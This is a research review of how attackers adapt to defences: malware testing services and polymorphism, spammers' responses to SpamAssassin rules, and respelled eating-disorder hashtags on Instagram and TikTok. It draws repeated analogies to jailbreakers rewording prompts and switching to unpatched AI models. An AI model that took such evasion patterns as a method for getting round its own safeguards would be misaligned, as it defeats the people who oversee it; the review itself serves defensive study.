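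Trend Micro's *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You* estimates that the service could have earned up to $15,000 a month in 2013, far less than bank fraud could bring in. Trend Micro, an antivirus company, could see part of Scan4You's traffic because the service blocked file scans from reporting back to the company but still used its live service to check web addresses. Those checks fell from autumn 2013 until about April 2016, while malware files were becoming more varied, according to Li and colleagues' figures. Demand for Scan4You was therefore a poor measure of how much criminals were altering their files.

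Scan4You went offline in May 2017 after the arrests. *Operators of Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Convicted* reports that Trend Micro expected Scan4You's users to move to VirusCheckMate, which it considered the only major rival left, but checks there didn't grow significantly. Trend Micro concluded that most users had stopped using public services of this kind.

They may have gone somewhere that Trend Micro wasn't watching. The Hacker News reported that on 27 May 2025 US, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized AVCheck, another testing service, along with three crypting sites. Criminals had used these sites for more than a decade, according to The Record, so AVCheck was probably already running when Scan4You closed. Dutch police called it one of the largest services of its type. As with sellers of jailbroken chatbots, it is hard to see what customers do after a supplier disappears.

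### Samples and families

Counting malware families is a better way to judge how inventive malware authors are than counting files. Two files that differ by a single bit count as two samples, even if they do the same thing. However, antivirus companies often disagree about which files belong to the same family.

Ugarte-Pedrero, Graziano and Balzarotti (2018), in *A Close Look at a Daily Dataset of Malware Samples*, examined everything a large security company received from its outside sources on 18 November 2015. They deliberately chose a busy day and focused on ordinary Windows programs. A tool then sorted as many of these programs as it could into families by comparing the names that different antivirus products gave them. The last row of the table is calculated from their figures.

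| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| New files of all kinds | 1,261,882 |
| Ordinary Windows programs | 172,612 |
| Windows programs assigned to a family | 118,605 |
| Families | 1,057 |
| Effective number of families | At most about 4.3 |

The effective number is low because two families, Allaple and Virut, supplied 59% of the files assigned to a family. (The study gives sizes only for the ten largest families. The figure of 4.3, again calculated from squared shares, assumes that all the others were equal in size, which gives the highest possible result.) Both families were over ten years old. Allaple makes several different copies of itself on each computer it infects, and Virut attaches itself to other programs, each of which then counts as a new malicious file. They could keep adding tens of thousands of samples a day even if nobody reacted to a patch or did anything else.

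New kinds of malware would be more likely to turn up among the files that the automatic methods couldn't classify. Those methods left about 26,000 programs for people to examine. From a sample, the researchers estimated that 5,400 to 7,600 of these were malicious, or 3% to 4% of the day's Windows programs. Some of the malicious programs probably belonged to known families too.

Virus writers copy from each other, so there are even fewer distinct ideas than families. By March 1990 three viruses, including 1260, were based on the version of Vienna printed in the book. Ször and Ferrie wrote in 2001 that the code of many Windows viruses was circulating online, and that making a new email worm took only the ability to cut and paste. Two families can also share a technique without sharing any code, as the rival polymorphic engines of 1993 did.

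### Whether faster updates had an effect

In the early 1990s, many users received new signatures monthly or less often, on disks or from newsletters. Daily updates over the internet became normal during the 2000s. Around 2008, antivirus companies also began checking suspicious files against their own servers. This cloud-based detection let them block a file everywhere within minutes of identifying it.

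Simple arithmetic suggests that faster updates produce more variants. Suppose each update completely blocks the file a criminal is using, and the criminal replaces it immediately. A year-long campaign would then require 12 files with monthly updates, 365 with daily updates and 8,760 with hourly updates. One packer can make all of them, so the criminal still needs only one technique. If a defence blocks exact files within minutes, the obvious response is to give every victim a different file, as server-side polymorphism does.

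The historical totals don't follow this pattern neatly. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues cite antivirus companies' reports that the number of unique malicious programs rose from under one million in 2008 to over one billion in 2014. Combining these figures with the earlier counts gives the following growth rates.

| Period | Typical updates | Malware count | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1992 to mid-1993 | Monthly or slower | 1,500 to 3,000 | 12 months |
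| 1996 to 2008 | Increasingly daily | Over 10,000 to under 1 million | 20 months or more |
| 2008 to 2014 | Cloud-based checks added | Under 1 million to over 1 billion | About 7 months or less |

Growth in malware counts slowed as antivirus updates went from monthly to daily, then sped up enormously when cloud-based checks arrived. Only the later rise fits the arithmetic. The counts are also hard to compare. Researchers in the early 1990s counted Tequila as one virus, while the later totals are of distinct files, so every differently encrypted copy of Tequila would have added to them. By 2014, companies were also collecting far more files and sharing them with each other.

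An antivirus company's response speed also depends on more than how often it updates its signatures. Ször and Ferrie explain that some metamorphic viruses needed new detection code, not just a new signature. If a product couldn't accept such code in its regular updates, users on some systems might wait weeks or months for it. Attackers had the most to gain from techniques that forced this slower kind of patch, however frequent the routine updates were.

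Crime for profit grew during the same period that antivirus updates became faster. Many of the best-known virus writers of the early 1990s wanted recognition from their peers, and a virus earned its author no money however far it spread. Scan4You's operators, by contrast, had been active since at least 2006 and were involved in selling prescription drugs through spam and spreading software that stole from bank accounts. Criminals like these earn more from each extra computer they infect, so they would have had reason to send out more malware even if antivirus updates had stayed as slow as they were in 1992. Faster internet connections also made malware cheaper to deliver.

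The strongest evidence of cause and effect comes from the design of particular viruses. One of Dark Avenger's viruses searched for the copyright notice of Vesselin Bontchev, a Bulgarian antivirus author, and froze the computer when it found it, so that Bontchev's program seemed to have caused the crash. Another virus from that time hid in a part of memory that most scanners didn't search. Virus writers also abandoned techniques that had become easy to detect. By March 1990 very few viruses still used the standard request to stay in memory, because monitoring programs had begun to watch for it. These design choices have no obvious purpose except to defeat a defence, so we can be fairly sure what the virus writers were reacting to. But we can't tell from them how many other new techniques the same people would have invented if nobody had been trying to stop them.

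## Spam filters and the techniques spammers kept or dropped

Counts of malware files don't separate new techniques from copies of old ones. Email spam provides a more useful record because SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, publishes its detection rules in dated releases. Researchers have run those rules on millions of old messages to measure how common each technique was before and after the filter began to detect it. Most techniques became rarer afterwards, but some became more common, and much of the decline might have happened without the filter.

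### How SpamAssassin scores a message

SpamAssassin runs hundreds of small tests on each message. Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) explain in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* that most of these tests look for a pattern in the text or in the headers, the lines that record a message's sender, subject and route. One pattern matches four misspellings of "Viagra". Each test that matches adds its score to the message's total, and the filter marks the message as spam if the total passes a threshold, usually 5.

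Suppose a filter gives a message 2.4 points for misspelling "Viagra", 1.5 for a subject line in capitals and 1.6 for an impossible date. These invented scores total 5.5, and the filter blocks the message. If the spammer corrects only the date, the total falls to 3.9 and the message gets through, even though it still has the misspelling and the capitals. Spammers can therefore keep using techniques that the filter detects, as long as they don't combine too many of them. A new rule can even make a spammer drop a different technique from the one it detects.

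SpamAssassin lists its rules and their default scores on its website, where spammers can read them too. Each rule is a patch with a known date, and studies of jailbreaks rarely have such dates. Researchers can also run a rule on mail that arrived years before the rule existed, to measure how common the technique was before the patch.

A spam filter rule matches only what its author described. If a spammer switches to a misspelling of "Viagra" that the rule doesn't cover, the technique seems to have died out, although the spammer has only made a new variant.

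### Techniques that died out and techniques that persisted

In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques*, Pu and Webb (2006) ran one release of SpamAssassin on a large archive of spam and sorted the techniques by how their use changed from month to month. They called a technique extinct if its use fell to zero or nearly zero during the study, and coexistent if spammers were still using it at the end, even though the filter could detect it. They called the rest, which fluctuated or showed mixed trends, complex.

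*Spam Construction Trends* (Irwin and Friedman, 2008) repeated the study on 169,274 messages that reached South African mail servers between July 2003 and August 2007. About 60% came from one personal mail server, and the rest came from a system that served about 3,000 school users. The table gives the number of tests in each category.

| Trend | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Extinct | 236 | 316 |
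| Coexistent | 64 | 197 |
| Complex | 195 | 111 |

About half of the techniques were extinct in both studies. The coexistent share rose from about an eighth to nearly a third, but this may not reflect any change in spammers' behaviour. Pu and Webb had not published exactly how they sorted the techniques, so Irwin and Friedman had to devise their own method. They also used a newer version of SpamAssassin, which included fewer than half of the older version's tests.

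The extinct category includes even techniques that hardly ever appeared. Irwin and Friedman's formula also rules out coexistence for any technique missing from the last month of data. Their collection averaged 3,385 messages a month, so a technique used in one of every 3,385 messages would be missing from an average month about 37% of the time by chance.

Each study used a single version of SpamAssassin, so neither could show whether a technique declined before or after the filter began checking for it.

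### Six releases and twelve years of spam

Calais Guerra and colleagues ran each of six SpamAssassin releases, dating from October 2002 to June 2009, on 2,223,353 messages that had arrived between March 1998 and February 2010. The messages came from spam traps, addresses that exist only to attract spam. The team switched off the tests that consult outside blocklists because old copies of those lists were not always available.

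SpamAssassin's developers changed many of its rules between releases. In the June 2004 release, for example, they dropped 315 of the previous 591 rules and added 187. For each release, Calais Guerra and colleagues counted how many of the new rules matched an average message in each year. This number peaked around the year of the release and then fell, except for the 2009 release, which was too recent to judge. They conclude that spammers notice when a filter detects their tactics and rely on them less.

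The team also compared how common each technique was before and after the release that first detected it, and found that most became rarer. The table gives six examples from the two extremes.

| What the rule detects | Release | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty imitation of Microsoft Outlook's message identifier | July 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| A subject line in capitals | October 2002 | 13% | 1% |
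| A message with web formatting and no plain-text version | July 2003 | 28% | 18% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | July 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| A sending computer whose name looks like a temporary internet address | June 2004 | 1% | 7% |
| The name of a drug in the sender's name | June 2009 | 1% | 8% |

The team lists the first three techniques as extinct, although the third still appeared in almost 20% of spam. The fifth probably spread because spammers were moving to networks of infected home computers, which often have names of this kind. Those networks could send enormous amounts of mail, so spammers had good reason to use them even if the names helped filters catch some messages.

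It is harder to show that the filter caused the declines. Developers write rules for techniques that are common at the time, and many of these will be close to their peak, so their use would tend to fall after the release even if no spammer knew about SpamAssassin. When the team looked for the release that best matched each message, every release except the oldest did best on spam from the year before it came out. We would expect this if developers wrote rules for recent spam and spam then kept changing.

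The January 2007 release seems to have provoked the most dramatic reaction from spammers. It was the best match for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. The team suggests that spammers quickly abandoned some peculiar tactics when the release appeared. However, Wang, Irani and Pu (2014) report in *Is Email Business Dying?* that one spam trap feeding the same archive accepted mail for any name at its address and collected a huge amount in 2006, mostly duplicates. The archive's owner then switched the trap off, which may be why some of the peculiar spam disappeared from the archive.

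The timing also raises doubts about whether SpamAssassin started the decline of HTML obfuscation, in which spammers used the code that formats web pages to hide words from filters. Pu and Webb had seen this technique rise in 2003 and decline slowly from the end of that year, and they credited filters. Calais Guerra and colleagues consider that explanation confirmed because SpamAssassin added rules against the technique in 2004. But the decline began about six months before the date they give for the release of those rules. Another filter may have started it, or spammers may have lost interest for other reasons.

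The team's ten leading examples of extinction all come from the 2002 and 2003 releases. For these rules, the "before" period starts in 1998 and the "after" period ends in 2010, which is long enough for spammers to have replaced their software several times for reasons unrelated to any one filter.

The evidence that many spammers did not react is stronger. The team grouped messages by which of the six releases had caught them. Every release caught one group, called "classical" spam, fairly easily. Releases up to 2005 missed most of another group, but the January 2007 release caught practically all of it. In 2010 the first group still made up about 20% of spam and the second almost 50%, so roughly 70% of 2010 spam belonged to groups that a three-year-old filter caught at least 98% of the time.

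Spammers were therefore using old and new techniques at the same time. Calais Guerra and colleagues think that some spammers relied on old software or still believed the old techniques worked. They also noticed that spam resembling that of 2006 was becoming more common again in 2010, and suggest that spammers had returned to a tactic that the 2009 release no longer detected well. If so, removing an old rule had made the filter vulnerable to that tactic again, and some of what looked new in the 2010 spam had been used before.

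Calais Guerra and colleagues cite an earlier finding that spam evolves slowly, which Terry Sullivan presented at a conference at MIT in January 2004. Sullivan analysed spam that Juntunen (2004) had saved since late 2000 and run through SpamAssassin, using principal component analysis to find groups of rules whose matches varied together. Calais Guerra and colleagues report that a pattern that stayed constant over time captured 70% of the information in the data, while one that changed over time captured 16%. Sullivan concluded that the extreme volatility of spam was a myth. Juntunen wrote on a mailing list that the collection held about 12,000 messages, but Calais Guerra and colleagues give the number as 2,500, so Sullivan may have used a sample. All the messages had been sent to one person.

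### The history of one rule

SpamAssassin's developers argued about how long a rule would last once spammers could read it. To show that some rules last a long time, the developer Justin Mason traced one in *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005). The rule recognised an unusual format for the line of characters that marks where each part of an email begins, such as the text or an attachment. It matched 17.4637% of the spam in the project's collection and none of the legitimate mail.

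A volunteer contributed the rule on 15 May 2004, and it entered the project's public code the next day. It reached ordinary users only in mid-September, with release 3.0.0, though Calais Guerra and colleagues date the release to June. The delay makes it possible to separate two kinds of reaction, because spammers who read the public code could have changed their messages from late May, while those who noticed only when their mail stopped arriving would have changed after September.

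Mason counted the rule's matches in every two-hour period from January 2004 to May 2005. The rule stayed about equally effective during the four months it was in the public code before release. It declined slowly after the release, and in May 2005, a year after publication, it still matched a good portion of spam. Publication alone seems to have had no effect, and use of the rule had at most a small one. Mason had no similar technique that the filter ignored to compare it with, so the slow decline could also be ordinary change. Mason picked the rule because it was very successful, so its history isn't typical.

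Mason offered two guesses about why spammers were so slow. He thought many used pirated copies of bulk-mail programs and couldn't get updates. The program set the format of the dividing line, so without an update they couldn't change it. SpamAssassin may also have been a minor target compared with the filters of AOL, then a very large internet provider, whose customers Mason considered more profitable victims.

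SpamAssassin's *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?* supports the first guess. It explains that most spammers no longer wrote their own software, so several months could pass between a new rule and an updated program, and many spammers kept using old versions for years. People who copied text could be just as slow to adapt. A rule for the phrase "My Wife, Jody", from a 1990s chain letter, still caught spam many years later because people kept copying the letter word for word.

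These spammers resembled the forum users who copied other people's jailbreak prompts. But anybody can reword a prompt in a few minutes, whereas a spammer with a pirated program might have had no way to change how it built messages. Spammers' slow reactions to filters are therefore weak evidence that jailbreakers will react slowly to patches.

Another contributor, Loren Wilton, had a very different impression, writing in SpamAssassin's *Rules Project* that a rule posted in full on the users' mailing list would lose about 80% of its effectiveness, usually within about 16 hours, and be nearly useless within a week. Describing a rule on the list without posting it did no harm, and neither did including it in the publicly downloadable files, which Wilton found "moderately strange".

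One explanation is that a few makers of spam programs read the mailing list but didn't study the downloads. Another is that people tended to post rules against whatever campaign was flooding their inboxes that day, and the campaign soon ended. Fawcett (2003), in *“In vivo” spam filtering*, gives the example of playing cards showing Iraq's most wanted men, which spammers advertised heavily in April 2003. The campaign stopped quickly, and the words peculiar to it were then of little use for detecting spam. But if campaigns ending were the whole explanation, rules that people only described should have faded too, and Wilton says they didn't. Wilton gives no counts, so it is impossible to tell how similar the two sets of rules were. Some of the posted rules became partly effective again a few months later, which suggests that spammers had dropped a technique and then returned to it.

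### Public and secret rules

Spammers can learn what a filter detects even when its rules are secret. Mason's *Spam* (2004) describes how a spammer would open an account with AOL, Yahoo, Hotmail or Gmail, send test messages to it and change them until they arrived. Criminals used Scan4You to test malware in much the same way, but spammers could test on the target's own service for free.

SpamAssassin's developers discovered this after misreading an earlier change in spam. Some filters calculate a short code, called a hash, from each known spam message and block any other message with the same code. After the release of Vipul's Razor, an open-source system that shared these codes, random text began to appear in spam. The random text made every copy different, as polymorphism does for viruses, so the codes no longer matched. The developers assumed that spammers were responding to Razor and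 two similar open-source systems.

The developers later found documentation for Send-Safe, a program for sending spam, which recommended the randomising as a way to get mail into AOL. AOL had a secret system of the same kind, and the instructions didn't mention the open-source ones. The developers had seen the new technique appear after a public patch whose date they knew, but spammers were reacting to AOL's filter, whose rules and dates the developers couldn't see.

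The same mistake could affect any study that uses SpamAssassin's releases to date when filters began to detect a technique, including the one by Calais Guerra and colleagues. If several filters began to detect a technique in the same year, SpamAssassin, the public one, will seem to have caused whatever spammers did next.

Mason's answer to spammers who read the rules was to update the rules faster. At first, new rules reached users only with a new version of the whole program. Another page of the *Rules Project* reports that rules lost their effectiveness too quickly for this schedule, and describes sa-update, a tool planned for release 3.1.0 that would deliver rules separately. SpamAssassin's *The “sought” ruleset* describes later rules that a program generated from spam traps every four hours, though the project has since withdrawn them.

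These updates ranged from yearly releases to new rules every four hours, so they could have been used to test whether faster updates make spammers change techniques more often, but nobody seems to have measured this. Separate updates also make the dates in Calais Guerra and colleagues' study less certain, because some rules in the last two releases may have reached users earlier.

*Issue #2* (2011), a newsletter for SpamAssassin users, shows how quickly spammers and filter writers could respond to each other. Some spammers got past a blocklist of harmful web addresses by linking to copies of their pages stored by Google. Within weeks, the newsletter's writer had written a rule against these links, and found them in 1% to 4% of spam. The spammers were probably reacting to the blocklist, since linking to Google's copies had little other purpose. But even a very effective blocklist had pushed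 only a small minority towards the trick.

### Why a detected technique could still pay

A spam-filtering rule protects only the people whose filter includes it. In the early 2000s, many people had a weak or outdated filter, or none at all, so a spammer whose messages were blocked for some recipients could still make money from the rest.

Conference notes from 2004 on SpamAssassin's wiki use a figure of 30 responses per million messages. At that rate, a spammer who sends ten million messages and earns $20 from each response would make $6,000 if no filter blocked them. Suppose a new rule then detects the spammer's program, and a program that evades the rule costs $1,000. The $20 and the $1,000 are invented.

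| Recipients whose filter has the rule | Earnings with the old program | Earnings with the new program |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5,700 | $5,000 |
| 50% | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| 95% | $300 | $5,000 |

The new program is worth buying for the spammer only if the rule protects more than a sixth of the recipients. Below that share, the spammer does better by ignoring the rule, however reliably it works for the people who have it.

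The spammer can also send more mail. If the rule protects half the recipients, 20 million messages from the old program bring in the original $6,000, assuming the spammer can find enough addresses and sending costs almost nothing. This is more profitable than buying the new program. If the rule protects 95% of recipients, the spammer would need to send 200 million messages, and a new technique becomes much more attractive. Partial protection may therefore lead to more spam without making it more varied.

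For similar reasons, criminals can be reluctant to build new exploits while many computers remain vulnerable to old ones. The same applies to jailbreakers who can switch to another company's unpatched model.

### Large providers and private filters

Since the early 2000s, much personal email has moved to a few large providers, such as Google and Microsoft, which run their own filters and keep training them on new mail. A filter change at one of these providers can protect a large share of all recipients at once, which should give spammers more reason to respond, and to do so quickly.

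The early evidence from large providers fits this prediction. AOL's filter led the makers of Send-Safe to add randomising, while SpamAssassin's rule about dividing lines had little visible effect for a year. At Hotmail, Microsoft's mail service, spammers sometimes adapted to a change within a week. According to the conference notes, a Yahoo employee said attackers needed about ten hours to get round a new fix to CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs. But the employee said some did it by paying people to type in the answers, which required no new technique.

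The notes also summarise a study of Hotmail's spam by Geoff Hulten of Microsoft. Volunteers labelled tens of thousands of messages a day from their own mail as spam or legitimate. Between 2003 and 2004, the average number of evasion tricks in a spam message rose from 1.33 to 1.73. The share of spam that disguised words reached 20%. Links to respectable websites, a trick absent from the 2003 sample, appeared in 10% of the 2004 sample.

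The rise in the average number of tricks per message is one of the few signs in the spam record that attackers used more techniques over time, but it doesn't show that more tricks were in circulation. If every spammer bought the same new program with one extra trick, the average would rise but spam would be no more varied. It is also uncertain which filter was responsible. The notes interpret the links to respectable sites as an attack on SURBL, a public blocklist of web addresses, rather than on Hotmail's own filter.

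For the following decade, the longest record is Wang and colleagues' study of 5.5 million messages from 1998 to 2013. After spam's share of all email fell to a five-year low in 2012, the security company Kaspersky claimed that email spam was dying. Wang and colleagues started from that claim and concluded that the business had become more "capricious" but wasn't dying.

Software sorted the messages' vocabulary into ten topics. Business news was the most common topic for most of the period before 2004. The leading topic then changed often until 2011, passing through software, sex products and medicines, among others. By the end it was account information, often in messages that imitated social networks. However, a change of topic isn't necessarily a change of technique. A spammer who uses the same program to advertise pills one year and send fake account warnings the next hasn't found a new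 way past a filter.

Some of the other changes look more like evasion. Spammers made less use of long lists of copied recipients, which filters had come to count as a sign of spam, though ordinary users had also become suspicious of them. The average spam message passed through two computers on its way to the recipient in 1998 and almost eight in 2013. Wang and colleagues think that spammers lengthened the route to make themselves harder to trace. They had no legitimate mail for comparison, so they couldn't rule out that ordinary messages were taking longer routes too. The archive's owner also warns, in *SPAM Archive*, that most of its messages contain forged headers, although the headers that record the route are harder to forge than the rest.

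The study can't show whether private filters sped up these changes, because it doesn't match the changes with dated updates to any filter. The messages also come from spam traps, which weren't behind any large provider's filter. A spammer who wrote special messages for Gmail users might never have sent them to a trap, so the archive could be missing the changes spammers made in response to private filters.

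Spam also spread beyond email. *The History of Digital Spam* (2019) describes forms that emerged in the 2010s, including automated accounts on social networks, false news websites and spam that uses AI to produce images or sound. It links them to the growth of social networks and advances in AI, which would have attracted spammers even if email filters had stopped improving in 2004. Better filters may also have pushed some spammers towards these forms.

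There seems to be no public count of spam techniques after 2013 to compare with the dates of filter changes. Google and Microsoft don't publish their rules, and a filter that retrains continuously may have no obvious release date. It is therefore unknown whether spammers in 2026 drop detected techniques faster than spammers did in the 2000s. The companies could find out by keeping old versions of their filters and running them on later spam, as Calais Guerra and colleagues did. They would also need to record when each technique first appeared.

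## Banned hashtags on Instagram

In April 2012 Instagram stopped its users from searching for some hashtags that promoted eating disorders. Hashtags let strangers find each other's posts, so a post whose tag is blocked can lose much of its audience. Some users began to misspell the tags, and researchers later counted the misspellings. Unlike most spammers, these users were ordinary people with nothing to sell, and many were probably ill. Misspelled tags became more common on Instagram after the block but not noticeably on Twitter, which had no such block, so the block probably caused much of the rise. But nearly all the misspellings are variants of one technique.

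### What Instagram restricted

The Next Web (2012) reported on 21 April that tags openly promoting anorexia and bulimia were no longer searchable, and that Instagram would add warnings to tags about self-harm in a later update. Instagram also said it would disable accounts that encouraged eating disorders, but would still allow posts about recovery.

The main study is Chancellor, Pater and colleagues' *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities* (2016). The team checked the 200 most popular tags in data collected in late 2014 and found 17 that Instagram had blocked or placed behind a warning. This check doesn't show when each restriction began. The team estimated the date of the block as 1 April 2012, about three weeks before the press reported the new rules, but some restrictions may have come much later. *Beyond the hashtag* (Gerrard, 2018) adds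 that Instagram never published a full list of blocked tags and that the list varied from day to day.

### How the researchers matched respellings to originals

Chancellor's team couldn't search for blocked tags directly, so they started with nine related tags that still worked, collected posts for 30 days and noted which other tags were popular on those posts. After they removed ambiguous tags and tags about recovery, 72 remained. They used these to collect 6.5 million posts dating from January 2011 to November 2014. For the 17 restricted tags, they wrote search patterns that allowed for extra or different letters, and checked the matches by hand. They found 672 variants, about 40 for each original. The originals and variants appeared in 2,416,259 posts.

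In *Characterizing Online Community Practices with Orthographic Variation*, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) used the same posts to measure how much each variant differed from the original hashtag. They counted the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, as Shen and colleagues did for jailbreak prompts. For example, turning "orchid" into "orkidd" takes three changes.

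| Changes from the original | Variants | Share of posts with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 253 | 41.1% |
| 2 | 221 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 108 | 9.6% |
| 4 | 50 | 10.4% |

The other 40 variants were further from the originals, and Stewart and colleagues left them out of this comparison because they were rare.

The tags in use were less varied than the total of 672 suggests. Variants with two changes made up a third of the total but appeared in only 2% of posts. Two of the three most common variants with one change are ordinary English words, a plural and an adjective, which people would have used without any block. A high number of changes is a poor sign of ingenuity, since five of the six most common variants with three or four changes merely add digits, underscores or repeated letters.

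About 48% of the posts used only the original spellings of the tags. Some of these posts were made before Instagram blocked the tags, and some of the tags only carried a warning, but other users seem to have kept using tags that no longer worked in searches, much as spammers kept using techniques that filters could detect. The true share may be higher, because the team could find a post with a blocked tag only if it also had a searchable one.

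### Growth of the site and the comparison with Twitter

The average share of posts with a variant was 13.1 percentage points higher after the block than before it. Heavily altered variants grew fastest. In Stewart and colleagues' model, the odds that a post contained a variant with four changes from the original rose by about 4% a week, while the odds for variants with one change fell slightly. Instagram may have blocked the simpler variants as it noticed them, which would have pushed users towards more elaborate ones. But neither study has a dated list of the variants that Instagram blocked, so this can't be checked.

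Instagram was also growing, from 1 million users to 15 million in 2011, according to BuzzFeed News' *Why Eating Disorders Are So Hard For Instagram And Tumblr To Combat*. More people will produce more distinct misspellings even if each person is no more likely to misspell a tag, so growth could account for many of the 672 variants. Growth doesn't explain why the share of posts with a variant rose, unless the new users differed from the old ones.

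They may well have differed. The Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, says that many users moved to Instagram after Tumblr and Pinterest banned similar material. TIME also reported that those two sites acted before Instagram did. The users who moved may have brought the habit of respelling with them.

Stewart and colleagues compared Instagram with Twitter, which did not restrict these tags. In their sample of 4,043 tweets from January 2012 to June 2014, only 15.0% had a variant, compared with 51.9% of the Instagram posts, and 23 tweets had a variant with more than one change. The share of tweets with a variant differed by 3.4 percentage points before and after April 2012, which could be chance. Although the sample is small, it would have revealed a change as large as Instagram's, which would have been about six times the standard error.

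This comparison with Twitter is better evidence that a block caused new variants than any we have for jailbreaks, where researchers have rarely had an unpatched system to compare, but it has gaps. Instagram had slightly more female users than Twitter, and people who disliked the block could have moved to Twitter and kept using the original tags there. The Instagram data also cover only the 17 restricted tags and their variants, so we can't tell whether people were respelling similar, unrestricted tags just as often. A count of misspelled fitness tags over the same years would help separate the effect of the block from a fashion for odd spellings. Such fashions exist because slang strengthens a group's sense of identity as well as hiding its meaning, as *Inside the world of non-suicidal self-injury e-communities* explains.

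### Newcomers and returning users

Stewart and colleagues found that users in their first ten weeks of posting this material used more variants, and more heavily altered ones, than users who had been posting for longer. We might expect the opposite if people respelled tags because their searches failed. Individuals tended to return to standard spelling over time, but the community moved away from it because new arrivals kept bringing in variants. Newcomers who went on to stay for at least ten weeks used variants the most.

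Stewart and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why newcomers used extreme spellings. The newcomers may have wanted to prove that they belonged, or to claim a tag as their own. Or they may have been returning users who had lost their previous accounts and wanted to avoid losing another. The last reason would mean that enforcement was driving the change, while the first two could apply even if Instagram hadn't blocked any tags. The researchers couldn't distinguish between the reasons because Instagram didn't let them see when each account was created.

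### Engagement and severity

Chancellor and colleagues found that posts with variants drew more engagement than other posts and more often discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts. The team's university announced the results under the headline *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help – It Makes It Worse* (Georgia Tech, 2016), which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

Blocking a tag makes posts under it harder to find, so they should get fewer likes. Posts with variant tags would then look popular by comparison, even if the block had not increased their own likes. After controlling for each user's usual popularity and the number of tags on a post, Stewart and colleagues found that more heavily altered tags were associated with slightly more likes but no more comments. Simply having a variant tag made no separate difference.

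The greater severity may reflect who kept posting. Suppose 100 people use a tag and 20 of them post about self-harm. If a block drives away half of the other 80 and none of the 20, the share who post about self-harm rises from 20% to 33% (20 of 60), although nobody has become more ill. Timing could also explain the greater severity. *The romanticisation of mental health problems in adolescents and its implications*, a review, summarises another study by Chancellor's group, which found that the severity of mental illness among these users increased over time. Since the most altered tags became common late in the period, their posts would tend to be more severe even if respelling had no effect.

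Other research suggests that restrictions can reduce harm. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) contrasts the Instagram result with a study of Reddit, which closed several hateful communities in 2015. Members who stayed on Reddit cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. That figure leaves out members who moved their hate speech to other sites. Closing a whole community is also a much broader measure than blocking a word.

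In *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?*, Lerman, Chu and colleagues (2024) compared eating disorder discussions on Twitter, Reddit and TikTok. Twitter, which moderated the least, had close-knit, isolated groups that glorified anorexia, while discussions on Reddit and TikTok focused more on recovery. Lerman and colleagues conclude that weak moderation lets harmful communities flourish. People who want such communities may also choose the platform that tolerates them, which would produce the same pattern. And because TikTok blocks searches for some of the worst terms, harmful videos there would have been harder for the researchers to find.

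### Leaving hashtags behind

Chancellor's team used search patterns that could only find tags resembling the originals. The team would have missed a code word that shared no letters with the original tag and any evasion that didn't involve a hashtag.

Gerrard looked for those other evasions by searching for accounts instead of tags. Of 1,612 posts from 74 public Instagram accounts, only 561 had any hashtag. The users identified themselves through signals in their profiles that members of the community would recognise. Some also wrote disclaimers to reassure moderators, or told followers about a backup account. Moving the signal from the tag to the profile is a different technique from respelling the tag, and counting hashtags would not detect it.

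It is less clear that the block led to this technique. Gerrard also examined 1,000 posts on Tumblr, which showed a supportive message when people searched for these tags but still displayed the results. Only 218 of those posts had hashtags, an even smaller share than on Instagram. People may have avoided tags to hide from relatives or strangers, or because they no longer needed them, since both sites automatically recommended similar posts to Gerrard. Gerrard chose accounts by the words in their profiles, which favours people who signal that way. The study also had no sample from before 2012.

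Self-harm communities on Instagram used both respellings and code words. *Impact of Web-Based Sharing and Viewing of Self-Harm–Related Videos and Photographs*, a review, describes a study by Moreno and colleagues of ambiguous tags that emerged after Instagram blocked searches for a plain one. According to another review, *Social Media Use and Mental Health*, Moreno's team identified ten such tags from 201 posts in June 2014, and only a third of the relevant tags triggered a warning. Search results for each tag grew substantially over 150 days. That doesn't show that use was speeding up, because search results accumulate even if people post at a constant rate.

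### Respelled tags on TikTok

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Bickham, Kazemi-Nia and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,816 TikTok videos about dieting, body image and eating disorders. It classified ten of the 612 tags that appeared at least 30 times as attempts to evade moderation. That count can't be compared directly with Instagram's 672 variants, because most of those might not have appeared 30 times in such a small collection.

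The five most common of the ten variants often appeared on videos that encouraged recovery. TikTok had also blocked a mainstream recovery tag, so some people may have misspelled it to reach others who were trying to get better. In that case the variants were a response to a false positive, as when programmers reword harmless requests that a safeguard classifier has blocked. Others may have been typing errors. TikTok had already blocked three of the remaining five.

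More recently, on 3 June 2025, TikTok said it had blocked searches for a popular weight-loss tag after pressure from European regulators, but it didn't say when the block began (The Star, 2025). TikTok redirected those searches to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders (Michigan Public, 2025). Marie Claire reported that a misspelled version of the tag soon took its place. One respelling doesn't show that the block made users more inventive, and without the block's exact date nobody outside TikTok can measure how long the replacement took.

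Indirect language isn't always a response to moderation. *Digital mental health and hidden support* examined posts in TikTok's self-harm communities and found that 82.2% of the titles didn't mention mental illness. None of the posts had a warning from TikTok, which may mean the coded language evaded moderation. But people also speak indirectly about self-harm in places with no moderation, because they are ashamed or want to be understood only by those who share the experience.

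### The cost of a better disguise

Respelling works well against a block that looks for an exact word. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, tested it against language models, which can often recognise a misspelled word. They disguised each of 20 false statements about COVID-19 in seven ways at five levels, producing 700 sentences. They asked seven models to detect the misinformation and, separately, to recover the original words.

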